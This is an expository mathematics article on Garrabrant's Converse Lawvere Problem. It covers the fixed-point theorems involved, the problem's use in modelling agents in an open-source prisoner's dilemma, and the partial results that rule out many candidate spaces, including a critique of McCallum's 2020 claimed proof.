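# The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem: is there a space whose points represent all its continuous functions?

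## What does the problem ask, and why would anyone want such a space?

The Converse Lawvere Problem belongs to topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with continuity. It is roughly the question of whether some space has enough points to represent all the continuous functions on itself. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed it on 31 March 2017 and posed a stronger version on 20 October in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017). The AI Alignment Forum republished both posts in November 2018. Qiaochu Yuan had asked the original question about three years before Garrabrant did, and had noted its connection to a theorem that William Lawvere published in 1969. Garrabrant came to the question from a model of agents that can inspect one another before they act, though most of the problem does not involve agents.

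A topological space is a set of points with a choice of which subsets count as "open". The open sets determine what it means for points to be near each other. A function between two spaces is continuous if, for every open set of outputs, the inputs that map into it also form an open set. For functions on the number line, this means that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. A function is surjective, or a surjection, if it reaches every point of its target.

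Write [0,1] for the interval of real numbers from 0 to 1, and [0,1]^X for the space of all continuous functions from X to that interval. (The exponent imitates arithmetic: there are k^n functions from a set of n elements to a set of k elements.) The first problem is then:

> Is there a topological space X with a continuous surjection f: X → [0,1]^X?

Garrabrant calls such an X a converse Lawvere space. The map f takes a point x and returns a function f(x), which takes a point y and returns a number. X cannot be a finite set of separate points. If it has n points, a function from X to [0,1] is a list of n numbers, so [0,1]^X is an n-dimensional cube, which n points cannot cover. Adding points to X gives f more inputs, but it usually also adds functions that f must reach.

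"f is continuous" only makes sense if the function space has a topology. We usually require that a function of two variables, from A×X to Y, be continuous exactly when the corresponding map from A into the space of functions X → Y is continuous. Escardó, Lawson and Simpson (2004) explain in *Comparing cartesian closed categories of (core) compactly generated spaces* that at most one topology on the function space meets this requirement. If X admits one for every target Y, then evaluation, which takes a function and a point and returns the function's value there, is continuous. Not every X admits one for every Y. Among Hausdorff spaces, where any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, exactly the locally compact ones do. Garrabrant therefore allowed X to come from any "convenient" category of spaces, a restricted class in which topologists have adjusted products and function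 spaces so that the requirement always holds.

Anyone who would rather not think about the topology of [0,1]^X can ask the question with two variables instead:

> Is there a space X and a continuous map h: X×X → [0,1] such that every continuous function q: X → [0,1] equals h(p,·) for some point p in X?

Here h(p,·) is the function that sends x to h(p,x). When the function space has the right topology, the two versions agree, with h(x,y) = f(x)(y). We can picture h as a table whose rows and columns are both labeled by the points of X. Each row is a continuous function on X, and the problem is to make every continuous function appear as a row.

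### Why the diagonal argument fails

Most mathematicians who meet this question for the first time will expect the answer to be no, by some version of Cantor's diagonal argument. Lawvere's theorem is the general form of that argument, and it shows exactly what the argument needs. Let A and B be sets, or spaces with a suitable notion of function space. If there is a surjection e: A → B^A, then every map φ: B → B has a fixed point, that is, a b with φ(b) = b. In the case of spaces all the maps are continuous. The proof takes three lines:

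1. Define q: A → B by q(x) = φ(e(x)(x)).
2. Since e is surjective, q = e(p) for some point p.
3. Then e(p)(p) = q(p) = φ(e(p)(p)), so e(p)(p) is a fixed point of φ.

In the first step, we apply φ to every entry on the table's diagonal, d(x) = h(x,x). In the second, we find a row that matches the resulting function, and in the third, we look at the entry where that row crosses the diagonal.

The proof of Lawvere's theorem uses surjectivity only once, to put a single function on the list, but that function has to be there exactly. A counterexample in nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of category theory, shows that good approximations are not enough. There, A is the natural numbers, B is the circle, and some sequence of elements of B^A comes as close as one likes to every element of B^A, yet a nontrivial rotation of the circle has no fixed point. The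 same construction works with [0,1] in place of the circle, so a space whose points only approximate all its functions is easy to find. The problem is hard because the points must represent every function exactly.

People mostly use the theorem to show that there is no surjection from A onto B^A, by finding a map from B to itself with no fixed point. For example, let B be the two-element set {true, false}. A function from a set A to B picks out a subset of A, so B^A amounts to the power set of A, the set of all its subsets. The map that swaps true and false has no fixed point, so there is no surjection from A onto its power set. This is Cantor's theorem, and the function q in the first line of the proof picks out Cantor's diagonal set, the set of all x in A that do not belong to the subset e(x).

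Like {true, false}, the circle has a continuous map to itself that moves every point, such as a quarter turn. Therefore no space X maps continuously onto the space of continuous functions from X to the circle. If a proposed construction of a converse Lawvere space would work just as well with the circle in place of [0,1], it contains a mistake.

Cantor's argument fails for the interval itself because it needs a continuous map φ from [0,1] to itself that moves every point, and no such map exists. For any continuous φ, the difference φ(t) − t is at least 0 when t = 0 and at most 0 when t = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in [0,1], and there φ(t) = t. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a closed ball in finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. The natural candidate, φ(t) = 1 − t, gives q(x) = 1 − h(x,x). In Cantor's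 setting the flipped diagonal differs from every row, but here it can be row p, provided that h(p,p) = 1/2. A discontinuous φ can move every number, for instance by sending everything up to 1/2 to 1 and everything above it to 0, but then q may not be continuous, so it need not appear in the table.

Counting does not rule out such a space either. A continuous function on [0,1] is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are only as many continuous functions from [0,1] to [0,1] as there are points in [0,1]. There is therefore a surjection from [0,1] onto the set of these functions, and the difficulty comes entirely from requiring it to be continuous.

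By Lawvere's theorem, if some A maps onto B^A, then every self-map of B has a fixed point. The "converse" in the problem's name is the question of whether the fixed-point property comes from such a surjection. The interval has the property, so the problem is whether some space X maps onto [0,1]^X. Soto-Andrade and Varela had already studied the converse in general in *Self Reference and Fixed Points* (1984). They conjectured that any structure with the fixed-point property inherits it from a larger "reflexive" structure, which can represent its own self-maps, and of which it is a retract (a part onto which the whole can be collapsed without moving the part). They proved this for certain partially ordered sets. However, continuity in that setting means preserving the limits of increasing chains, so their theorem does not provide a space for the interval with its ordinary topology.

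### What a solution would unify

If a converse Lawvere space existed, the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem would follow from the three-line proof above. Given a continuous φ: [0,1] → [0,1], the function φ(h(x,x)) is continuous on X, so it is row p for some point p, and h(p,p) is a fixed point of φ. This proof does not use the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function passing from positive to negative must cross zero.

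Garrabrant's second reason for caring about the problem, aimed at readers with little interest in agents, is that it could connect two families of fixed-point theorems that keep turning up in decision theory. Lawvere's family includes Cantor's theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the existence of programs that print their own source code. Brouwer's family includes the intermediate value theorem and Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees that games have Nash equilibria. A diagonal argument builds its fixed point out of self-reference, while Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists but gives no way of finding it. A single space X would make the simplest member of Brouwer's family a special case of Lawvere's. McCallum (2020) pursued the same aim in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, but with a modified version of Lawvere's theorem, because the paper also offers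 a proof that no converse Lawvere space exists.

The hope has some basis, because the derivation works in a topos, a self-contained mathematical universe with its own internal logic. Bauer and Hanson (2024) built this topos in *The Countable Reals*, and in it the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail. Inside it the natural numbers N map onto the real numbers, and also onto [0,1]^N, the set of all sequences of numbers in [0,1]. The second fact is the premise of Lawvere's theorem, with N in the role of X. Bauer and Hanson then get Brouwer's theorem in a few lines for the interval, and also for cubes of every finite dimension, since one sequence can encode several. The circle test holds in the topos as well, because rotations still have no fixed points, so N does not map onto the sequences of points on a circle. Garrabrant asks whether some richer space could play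 the same role in ordinary mathematics, where N is far too small.

### The stronger question

The second problem replaces surjectivity with something more demanding. A continuous function f: X → Y is ubiquitous if for every continuous function g: X → Y there is a point x with f(x) = g(x). No continuous g can avoid f everywhere. Garrabrant asked:

> Is there a topological space X with a ubiquitous function f: X → [0,1]^X?

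Every ubiquitous map is surjective, because for each target point y it must agree somewhere with the constant function with value y. But a continuous surjection need not be ubiquitous. The map f that wraps the interval once around the circle is surjective, yet it never agrees with the continuous map that sends each t to the point diametrically opposite f(t). The identity map from [0,1] to itself is ubiquitous, because it agrees with g wherever g(t) = t, and every continuous g from [0,1] to itself has such a fixed point.

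As that last example suggests, ubiquity adds a stronger fixed-point property. Let f: X → Y be ubiquitous and let ψ: Y → Y be continuous. Applying the definition to g(x) = ψ(f(x)) gives a point x where f(x) = ψ(f(x)), so f(x) is a fixed point of ψ. When Y = [0,1]^X, this means every continuous self-map of the function space has a fixed point, whereas a solution to the first problem gives this only for self-maps of the interval.

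This is much stronger, and would imply Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension. Every constant function is a row of the table, so each column takes all values between 0 and 1. We can therefore choose a column and n points x_1, …, x_n at which its values are all different. Composing the column with narrow, non-overlapping bumps around those values gives continuous functions b_1, …, b_n from X to [0,1] such that b_i is 1 at x_i and 0 at the other chosen points. Now let φ be a continuous map from the n-dimensional cube to itself. Given a function F in [0,1]^X, we apply φ to the list of its values at x_1, …, x_n and use the n resulting numbers as the heights of the bumps b_1, …, b_n. This defines a continuous self-map of [0,1]^X, so it fixes some F, and the values of that F at x_1, …, x_n form a fixed point of φ.

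Ubiquity means that for any other continuous table k: X×X → [0,1], some point p has the same row in both tables, so that h(p,y) = k(p,y) for all y. Surjectivity is the special case in which all the rows of k are identical. Ubiquity also covers tables whose rows differ, so p's row can refer to p's own place in the table, which the agents need.

### Agents that read one another

An agent observes something and then chooses between two actions, possibly at random. Its policy is a function from what it might observe to a number in [0,1], the probability of the first action. If the agent observes only another agent, its policy is a function on the space X of agents, and f: X → [0,1]^X sends each agent to its policy. Garrabrant wants policies to be continuous, and f as well, because a small change in an agent should make a small change in its policy, and other agents will be responding to that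 policy. The map f should also be surjective, so that for each continuous policy there is an agent that carries it out. A space X with such an f is a converse Lawvere space, and if none exists, no space of agents can have all these properties.

The game is an open-source prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can inspect the other before moving. Write f_A(B) for the probability that A cooperates when it faces B; in the table this is h(A,B). Garrabrant sets A's payoff at

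U_A(B) = 2f_B(A) − f_A(B).

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two cooperators get 2 − 1 = 1 each, and two defectors get 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. If the opponent's move were fixed in advance, defecting would always yield 1 more than cooperating, but here the opponent looks at the agent before choosing its move.

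Surjectivity gives each agent A a partner A′ that treats everyone the way they treat A. For fixed A, the function that sends B to f_B(A) is continuous, so it is the policy of some agent A′, which means f_A′(B) = f_B(A) for all B. This is close to fairness, but A′ responds to how B treats A rather than how B treats A′. If A always defects, and B defects against A but would cooperate with A′, then A′ still defects against B.

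A fair agent would be its own partner, and to get one Garrabrant uses ubiquity. For each agent B let g_B be the policy of treating everyone as they treat B, so that g_B(A) = f_A(B). The policy g_B varies continuously with B, so f must agree with g at some agent. Call it FairBot, FB for short. Its policy is f_FB = g_FB, and therefore

f_FB(A) = f_A(FB) for every agent A.

In the table, FairBot's row is the same as its column. Garrabrant remarks that this may not need the full strength of ubiquity, which is the simplest property that suffices. An agent A that faces FairBot gets a payoff of 2f_FB(A) − f_A(FB). Since the two probabilities are equal, this is f_A(FB), A's own probability of cooperating, so A does best against FairBot by cooperating with probability 1.

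Applying ubiquity in the same way to the policies 1 − f_A(B) gives an agent called UnfairBot, UB, with f_UB(A) = 1 − f_A(UB) for every A. It does the opposite of whatever is done to it. When UnfairBot plays FairBot, fairness requires the two probabilities to be equal and unfairness requires them to add up to 1, so both are 1/2, and each player's expected payoff is 2 · 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2. If agents had to give a definite yes or no, the two requirements would contradict each other. Probabilities allow both because the map sending t to 1 − t has a fixed point in the interval, the same fact that stopped the diagonal argument.

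FairBot's definition doesn't determine how it plays against itself. Setting A = FB in its equation gives f_FB(FB) = f_FB(FB), which holds for any value. Two copies of FairBot might therefore cooperate with any probability from 0 to 1, and their payoff could be anywhere in the same range. By ubiquity, for a small ε > 0 there is also a more generous agent that cooperates with each opponent with probability ε more than the opponent cooperates with it, up to a maximum of 1. If this agent cooperates with itself with probability s, then s is the smaller of 1 and s + ε, so s = 1. The drawback is that an agent that always defects can now gain 2ε from it.

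Modal combat, a framework in which agents reason about one another through formal proofs, has an earlier agent called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. That agent may defect against an opponent that does cooperate if the cooperation is unprovable, whereas the FairBot of a ubiquitous converse Lawvere space always cooperates with exactly the same probability as its opponent. As Garrabrant notes, a FairBot in this stronger sense already exists among programs with access to a reflective oracle, a randomised device that answers questions about the behaviour of such programs, but that setting also involves computability.

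## Which spaces have been ruled out?

Lawvere's theorem does not rule out a converse Lawvere space, but another argument might, as happened with ordered sets. Every order-preserving map from the two-element order {0 ≤ 1} to itself has a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem does not rule out an ordered set Y with an order-preserving surjection onto the set of order-preserving maps from Y to {0 ≤ 1}. But Trimble proved in *Cantor's theorem for posets* that no such Y exists.

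The search for a topological space with this property goes back at least to 2007, when Andrej Bauer asked in *On a proof of Cantor's theorem* (Mathematics and Computation) whether the real line maps continuously onto the space of continuous functions from the line to [0,1]. He took the distance between two functions to be the largest gap between their values. A reader replied that no such map exists. If one did, the images of the rationals would be a countable dense subset of the function space, because the rationals are dense in the line. The function space has no countable dense subset, because for each set of integers there is a continuous function equal to 1 on that set and 0 at all other integers. There are uncountably many of these functions, and any two are at distance 1. This argument depends on Bauer's choice of distance, which makes continuity harder to achieve than Garrabrant's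 problem requires, so excluding the line from that problem takes more work.

### Choosing fixed points continuously

Garrabrant at first wanted f to be a homeomorphism, a continuous bijection whose inverse is also continuous. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2018) credits Sam Eisenstat, a fellow researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with proving that this is impossible.

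Lawvere's proof finds a fixed point of φ by taking the row p that equals φ(h(x,x)). If f has a continuous inverse, p varies continuously with φ, and so does the fixed point h(p,p). For x in [0,1], let k_t(x) be x + t, with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. When t > 0, k_t moves every number below 1 upwards, so its only fixed point is 1. When t < 0, its only fixed point is 0. The maps k_t change continuously as t increases through 0, but their fixed point jumps from 0 to 1, so f cannot have a continuous inverse.

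Replacing the interval with a bigger convex set would not help. *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (Szymik, 2013) proves that among convex subsets of Banach spaces (complete normed vector spaces), only single points allow fixed points to be chosen continuously across every continuous family of maps.

Eisenstat's argument is about homeomorphisms, but we can extend it to show that no solution f has a continuous right inverse, that is, a continuous s: [0,1]^X → X with f(s(q)) = q for every q. The proof uses only a continuous way to pick a row for each function, so it still works when a function has more than one row. Higuchi (2025) proves the corresponding positive statement in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*. If an object represents its own self-maps, a right inverse turns Lawvere's proof into a single map that takes each self-map to one of its fixed points.

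The extension rules out part of a proposal by Marcello, a commenter on Garrabrant's post. Suppose that X is a reflexive domain, meaning that there is a continuous surjection F: X → X^X onto its own self-maps. Suppose also that [0,1] is a retract of X, with continuous maps i: [0,1] → X and r: X → [0,1] such that r(i(t)) = t. Then sending x to r∘F(x) gives a surjection onto [0,1]^X. Another commenter pointed out that domain theory, a branch of mathematics that models computation, already has spaces homeomorphic to their own space of self-maps. But if F has a continuous right inverse S, then q ↦ S(i∘q) is a continuous right inverse for the new surjection, which we have just shown is impossible. Since a homeomorphism has a continuous inverse, the proposal fails for every X homeomorphic to X^X. It could work only if F has no continuous right inverse.

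Higuchi's survey contains an example of this. The points are the sets of natural numbers. A set encodes a list of instructions of the form "output n once the input contains this finite set", and every continuous self-map has such a list. The map from lists to self-maps has a continuous right inverse, which sends a self-map to the list of all its correct instructions. But in this topology the only open set containing the empty set is the whole space, so every continuous map from the space to [0,1] is constant, and the interval can't be a retract.

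### The diagonal agrees with every function somewhere

If X is a converse Lawvere space with table h, then its diagonal map d(x) = h(x,x) is ubiquitous, meaning that it agrees somewhere with every continuous function from X to [0,1]. This restriction has no source to cite, but the proof is short. Any continuous g: X → [0,1] is row p of the table for some p, so g(p) = h(p,p) = d(p). Lawvere's theorem for the interval is the special case g = φ∘d, where φ is a continuous map from [0,1] to itself and d(p) is a fixed point of φ.

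So even the first of Garrabrant's two problems requires a ubiquitous map, although its target is only the interval and not [0,1]^X. Włodzimierz Holsztyński had already studied ubiquitous maps in the 1960s and called them universal.

Because d agrees with every constant function somewhere, it takes every value in [0,1], so X can't be countable. We can also rule out many uncountable spaces. Suppose some clopen set C contains every point where d ≤ 1/3 and no point where d ≥ 2/3. Let g be 1 on C and 0 elsewhere, which is continuous because C is clopen. Since d < 2/3 on C and d > 1/3 outside C, g never agrees with d, so no row of the table can equal g.

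A space is strongly zero-dimensional if such a C exists for every continuous real function d, so no strongly zero-dimensional space is a converse Lawvere space. This excludes all discrete spaces, the Cantor set and the irrational numbers. It also excludes a natural model of agents, in which each agent is an infinite string of bits and two agents are close if their strings share a long initial segment. The space of these strings is the Cantor set.

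### Functions that need more precision than the table has

The real line has no clopen subsets except itself and the empty set, so the previous argument does not apply to it. David Simmons found a different one in the comments on Garrabrant's post, and Alex Mennen, who had found errors in earlier versions, wrote up the results as three theorems. There is no solution if

1. X is a metric space and "continuous" means uniformly continuous throughout,
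2. X is a metric space and "continuous" means uniformly continuous on bounded sets, or
3. X is a locally compact Polish space and "continuous" has its ordinary meaning.

A function is uniformly continuous if for each ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any two inputs less than δ apart have outputs less than ε apart. If h is uniformly continuous, the same δ works for all its rows, and the idea is to construct a function g that needs a smaller one.

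To prove the first theorem, choose δ so that no row changes by as much as 1/2 between points less than δ apart. Suppose X has distinct points x and y less than δ apart. Let g(z) be the distance from z to y divided by the distance from x to y, capped at 1. Then g is uniformly continuous, but it rises from 0 at y to 1 at x, so it is not a row. If X has no such pair, every function on X is uniformly continuous, and by Cantor's theorem one of them is not a row.

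The second theorem needs a sequence of pairs, because rows labeled by distant points may need ever finer precision. Fix a base point, and take a bounded set that contains distinct points as close together as we like. (If no bounded set does, Cantor's theorem applies again.) From this set, choose pairs (x_k, y_k) so close together that no row labeled by a point within distance k of the base point changes by as much as 2^−k between them. Writing ρ for distance, Simmons's function is

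g(z) = inf_k j(ρ(z, y_k)).

Here j is an increasing, uniformly continuous function with j(0) = 0, capped at 1, and steep enough near 0 that j(ρ(x_k, y_k)/6) > 2^−k for every k. Simmons drops some pairs and swaps the two points in others so that every y_l is at least ρ(x_k, y_k)/6 away from x_k. Therefore g(y_k) = 0 and g(x_k) > 2^−k. For any p, once k exceeds the distance from p to the base point, g changes more between x_k and y_k than row p does.

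Mennen's write-up leaves out the j in this formula. It also takes the precision of h from only one bounded set, so it handles only the rows labeled by points of that set. Simmons's own comments use larger and larger balls, as above, which covers every row.

The third theorem follows from the second. In a locally compact Polish space, we can choose a metric that gives the same topology and makes closed bounded sets compact. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so under this metric every continuous function is uniformly continuous on bounded sets.

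Simmons and Mennen disagreed about which theorem matters for agents. Simmons thought ordinary continuity was rarely the right notion in practice, and that uniform continuity on bounded sets better captures how a small change in input makes a small change in output. Mennen defended ordinary continuity as a stand-in for computability, since every computable function is continuous and every continuous function is computable with the help of some oracle. Uniform continuity matches computability less closely. A constant function with an uncomputable value is uniformly continuous, while sin(1/x) on the numbers above 0 and up to 1 is computable but not uniformly continuous. Simmons answered that uniform continuity does give an algorithm if one can already compute the function on a dense sequence and how precise its input must be, and that Bishop and Bridges's standard textbook on constructive analysis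 uses uniform continuity on bounded sets. In his write-up, Mennen concedes that uniform continuity is the right requirement for an agent that must compute its policy to a given precision with resources that don't depend on what it observes. The first theorem rules out a metric space of such agents, but Garrabrant asked only for continuity, so his problem needed a stronger theorem.

### Countable unions of compact sets

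No infinite compact Hausdorff space X maps continuously onto [0,1]^X, because a continuous image of a compact space is compact and [0,1]^X is not. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended this result by proving that no Hausdorff space X maps continuously onto [0,1]^X if it is both σ-compact (a countable union of compact sets) and Fréchet–Urysohn. A space is Fréchet–Urysohn if, whenever a point lies in the closure of a set, some sequence in the set converges to that point. All metric spaces have this property.

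Armstrong uses the compact-open topology on [0,1]^X, in which functions converge if they converge uniformly on each compact set. A continuous h always gives a continuous f into this topology, so the theorem also answers the two-variable question for these spaces. The proof has four steps.

1. If X is discrete, Cantor's theorem applies. Otherwise X contains a sequence of points y_1, y_2, … converging to a different point y_∞. Let Y be the sequence together with its limit.
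2. Restricting functions from X to Y gives a continuous map from [0,1]^X to [0,1]^Y. It is surjective by Tietze's extension theorem, which says that a continuous function from a closed subset of a normal space to [0,1] extends to the whole space.
3. No compact subset of [0,1]^Y contains a nonempty open set. An open condition on a function on Y leaves it free to stay a fixed amount away from its limit as far along the sequence as we like, and then to drop to the limit. By Ascoli's theorem, the functions in a compact set must all settle down to their limits together.
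4. If X is the union of compact sets K_1, K_2, …, a surjection f would make [0,1]^Y the union of their images, which are compact and so contain no nonempty open set. But [0,1]^Y is a complete metric space, and Baire's theorem says that countably many closed sets of this kind can't cover one.

Step 2 requires X to be normal, meaning that disjoint closed sets have disjoint neighbourhoods. Armstrong removed this assumption. The supposed surjection makes [0,1]^X normal, so one can extend functions there and pull them back to X.

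The theorem excludes every manifold, and every countable union of manifolds inside a Euclidean space. It also implies Simmons's third theorem, since locally compact Polish spaces are σ-compact.

Armstrong had earlier proposed a solution of this kind, with X the real line minus the natural numbers. The proposal placed [0,1]^X inside a product of countably many intervals, covered its closure with a space-filling curve, and kept only the part of the curve's domain that maps into [0,1]^X. If that part were a countable collection of points and intervals, X could map onto it. Armstrong withdrew the proposal. It fails because such a collection is σ-compact, so by the theorem it can't map onto [0,1]^X.

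### Every Polish space

Polish spaces that are not σ-compact remained candidates. The standard example is Baire space, the set of all infinite sequences of natural numbers, in which two sequences are close if they agree on a long initial stretch. Mennen doubted that such spaces were promising, because it is unclear whether a suitable topology on [0,1]^X exists when X is a Polish space that is not locally compact. The two-variable question makes sense for these spaces even if no such topology exists.

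Baire space is strongly zero-dimensional, so the diagonal argument excludes it. The other cases reduce to the strongly zero-dimensional case, though we have no source to cite for this reduction or for the diagonal lemma. We start with X = [0,1], where the reduction is easiest to see. The Cantor set K is a closed subset of [0,1], and there is a continuous surjection u: K → [0,1]. Given a solution h on [0,1], we define H(a,b) = h(u(a),b) for a and b in K. Any continuous function on K extends to a continuous function on [0,1], and this extension is row p of h for some p. Since p = u(a) for some a in K, the original function is row a of H. So K would be a converse Lawvere space, which is impossible because K is strongly zero-dimensional.

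For a Polish space X that is not σ-compact, Baire space plays the part of K. It needs to have the same two properties:

- X contains a closed copy B of Baire space. This is a theorem of Hurewicz, which *The Hurewicz dichotomy for generalized Baire spaces* (2015) gives in the form that a Polish space is σ-compact exactly when it contains no such copy.
- There is a continuous surjection u: B → X, because every nonempty Polish space is a continuous image of Baire space.

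Let H(a,b) = h(u(a),b) on B×B. By Tietze's theorem, each continuous function on B extends to a continuous function on X. The extension is row u(a) of h for some a in B, so the original function is row a of H. Baire space would therefore be a converse Lawvere space. Together with Armstrong's theorem for the σ-compact case, this shows that no Polish space is a solution. Mennen had singled out Polish spaces because their computable versions provide a good notion of computability, so the result also rules out a computable Polish space as a solution.

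The same proof also works for analytic sets, which include all Borel sets. An analytic set is a subset of a Polish space that is a continuous image of a Polish space. *On effective compactness and sigma-compactness* (2011) includes Hurewicz's theorem that any non-σ-compact analytic set has a relatively closed subset homeomorphic to Baire space. So no analytic set is a converse Lawvere space.

### When a space has to be its own parameter space

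Topologists study tables like h under another name, but usually with different spaces for the rows and the columns. In the terminology of Fairey, Gartside and Marsh (2005), in *Cardinal invariants of universals*, a space Y parametrises a "continuous function universal" for X if there is a continuous function F on X×Y such that every continuous real-valued function on X equals F(·,y) for some y. Finding some Y is trivial, since a discrete space with one point for each function will do. The hard part of Garrabrant's problem is that Y has to be X. (The values must also lie in [0,1]. If they could be any real numbers, Lawvere's theorem would exclude Y = X, because t ↦ t + 1 has no fixed point.)

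Many theorems about universals still apply because they only need a table that represents all zero sets, and the table of a converse Lawvere space does this. A zero set is the set of points where some continuous function equals 0. The theorems assume that X is Tychonoff, meaning that its points are closed and, for any closed set and any point outside it, some continuous function to [0,1] is 0 at the point and 1 on the set.

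Fairey and colleagues proved inequalities that, when Y = X, restrict any Tychonoff solution. For instance, all its subspaces have countable dense subsets if and only if all its subspaces are Lindelöf (every open cover has a countable subcover). This equivalence can fail when X and Y are different spaces. Under an extra set-theoretic assumption, Fairey and colleagues constructed a space with only the first property whose zero sets are parametrised by a space with only the second.

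No Tychonoff solution is a continuous image of a Polish space. To prove this, we use networks, which are families of sets, not necessarily open, such that every open set is a union of members of the family. In a Tychonoff solution, the smallest network is as large as the smallest base. Suppose a Tychonoff solution X is a continuous image of a Polish space. The images of the sets in a countable base for the Polish space form a countable network for X, so X has a countable base too. X is then homeomorphic to an analytic subset of a Polish space, and we have already excluded such subsets.

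For σ-compact Tychonoff solutions, we can also drop Armstrong's assumption that the space is Fréchet–Urysohn. *Topology of Function Spaces* (Marsh, 2004) showed that if a σ-compact space parametrises the zero sets of a Tychonoff space X, then X is metrisable. A σ-compact Tychonoff solution parametrises its own zero sets, so it would be metrisable and therefore Fréchet–Urysohn, and Armstrong's theorem excludes it. A Tychonoff solution with a countable network would thus have to be homeomorphic to a non-analytic subset of a Polish space, such as the complement of a non-Borel analytic set. These arguments leave open whether a Tychonoff solution without a countable network exists.

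## Did the 2020 paper settle the question?

McCallum's preprint of May 2020 claims two results, but neither proof works. The first result is that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, implies that no converse Lawvere space exists. A valid proof would make all these partial results unnecessary, and the claim may still be true. The second is a positive answer to a relaxed problem, in which the same set of points has a finer topology (with more open sets) when the points stand for agents and a coarser one when they are the inputs that agents respond to.

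The relaxed problem grew out of a mistaken solution to the original one. McCallum announced that solution in a comment on Garrabrant's post and said it had gone to the journal *Geometry and Topology*. The proposed space was the set of all strings of bits of length ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal, with two strings counting as close if they share a long countable initial segment. The mistake, which Alex Mennen found, was that the construction needed a coarser topology on the inputs than on the agents. McCallum kept the two-topology version as a separate result, then added another condition for it to satisfy. On 4 May 2020 McCallum announced the preprint in a forum post, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. By then the proposed answer to the original question had changed from yes to no.

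### The argument from weak arithmetic

Lawvere's proof is constructive, in that, given the row p, the fixed point is the entry h(p,p). Brouwer's theorem is not constructive in general, so a surjection that yielded it would have to supply the missing information. McCallum moves a supposed solution into a model of arithmetic too weak for Brouwer's theorem, to try to show that no surjection can do this.

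The argument uses two axiom systems for the natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. RCA_0 guarantees only the sets computable from sets already given. WKL_0 adds weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite binary tree has an infinite branch. The computable sets form a model of RCA_0 but not of WKL_0, because Kleene found an infinite computable binary tree with no infinite computable branch. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter 2008) explains that Brouwer's theorem for the square is equivalent to weak König's lemma if we assume only RCA_0. The theorem therefore fails in some models of RCA_0.

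The impossibility proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose there is a converse Lawvere space with surjection f. Use a Skolem hull argument, which extracts a small structure with the same properties as a large one, to replace the space and f with copies that appear at a countable stage α of a hierarchy of sets.
2. Choose a real number r such that L_α[r], the collection of sets that one can build from r in α steps, contains the relevant continuous maps from [0,1] to itself.
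3. Choose a model S of RCA_0, but not of WKL_0, that contains a code for all of L_α[r].
4. Following Stephen Simpson's textbook *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, construct in S a continuous map φ from [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point in L_α[r].
5. Since Lawvere's proof is constructive, it should work in S and produce a fixed point of φ, which is a contradiction.

We have no published source for these objections, but they rely only on standard facts. The problem is in step 4, because the known construction of a map without computable fixed points needs at least two dimensions. Potgieter describes Günter Baigger's version, a computable map of the square that moves every computable point. Baigger starts with a sequence of rectangles that cover all the computable points but not the whole square. He defines the map in stages, and at each stage the points near the edge of the region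 covered so far move towards a target outside it. The targets converge to a point with uncomputable coordinates, which the finished map fixes. Whenever the target changes, the direction of motion must turn continuously from the old target to the new one. In the plane the direction can rotate, but on a line the displacement can change from left to right only by passing through zero, which creates a fixed point.

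Every continuous map φ from [0,1] to itself in a model of RCA_0 has a fixed point in that model. If φ fixes a rational number, we are done. Otherwise, for every rational q, φ(q) is either above or below q, and a good enough approximation to φ(q) tells us which. We start with the whole interval, where φ moves the left end up and the right end down. Then we halve it repeatedly, each time keeping a half with the same property. The endpoints converge to a fixed point that we have computed from φ, so the model contains it. This is the usual proof of the intermediate value theorem, and RCA_0 is strong enough for it. Brattka (2021), in *RCA0 versus WKL0 versus ACA0*, also states that computable maps of the interval always have computable fixed points and that the equivalence with weak König's lemma starts in dimension two.

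The one-dimensional case is still partly non-constructive, because no single algorithm finds a fixed point for every φ. Taylor (2019), in *constructive Brouwer fixed point theorem*, gives the standard example of a function that rises, stays flat for a stretch, and then rises again. If we can't tell whether the flat stretch is slightly above or slightly below zero, we can't tell at which end of it to look for the zero. But this, like the jump in Eisenstat's argument, only prevents us from choosing fixed points by a uniform rule, while McCallum's proof requires a map that has no fixed point in the model at all.

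Step 4 can hold if it is read literally, but step 5 then fails. Step 4 only says that φ is in S and has no fixed point in L_α[r]. Some maps on the interval satisfy this, such as the constant map whose value is a number with binary digits that encode L_α[r], since that number is in S but not in L_α[r]. Step 5 fails because a real converse Lawvere space is uncountable, so S can't contain a code for it. At best, S contains a code for a countable imitation built from the sets in L_α[r]. This imitation only has to represent functions in L_α[r]. Since φ is not in L_α[r], the imitation need not have a row equal to φ(h(x,x)), which Lawvere's proof requires.

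Replacing the interval with the square would not fix this. Because α is a limit ordinal, L_α[r] contains every set of numbers arithmetically definable from its members. In particular, it contains an infinite branch of each of its infinite binary trees, so Brouwer's theorem holds in L_α[r] in every finite dimension. Any map with no fixed point in L_α[r] must therefore come from outside L_α[r], and again the imitation need not represent it.

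McCallum summarizes the idea by saying that the surjection would have to encode everything non-constructive about Brouwer's theorem. Surjections do this in Bauer and Hanson's topos, so the requirement isn't absurd in itself. They come from a sequence of numbers in [0,1] that Joseph Miller discovered. If one program can compute a number in [0,1] from every possible description of the sequence, that number is already in the sequence. The sequence supplies the missing information, and no contradiction follows.

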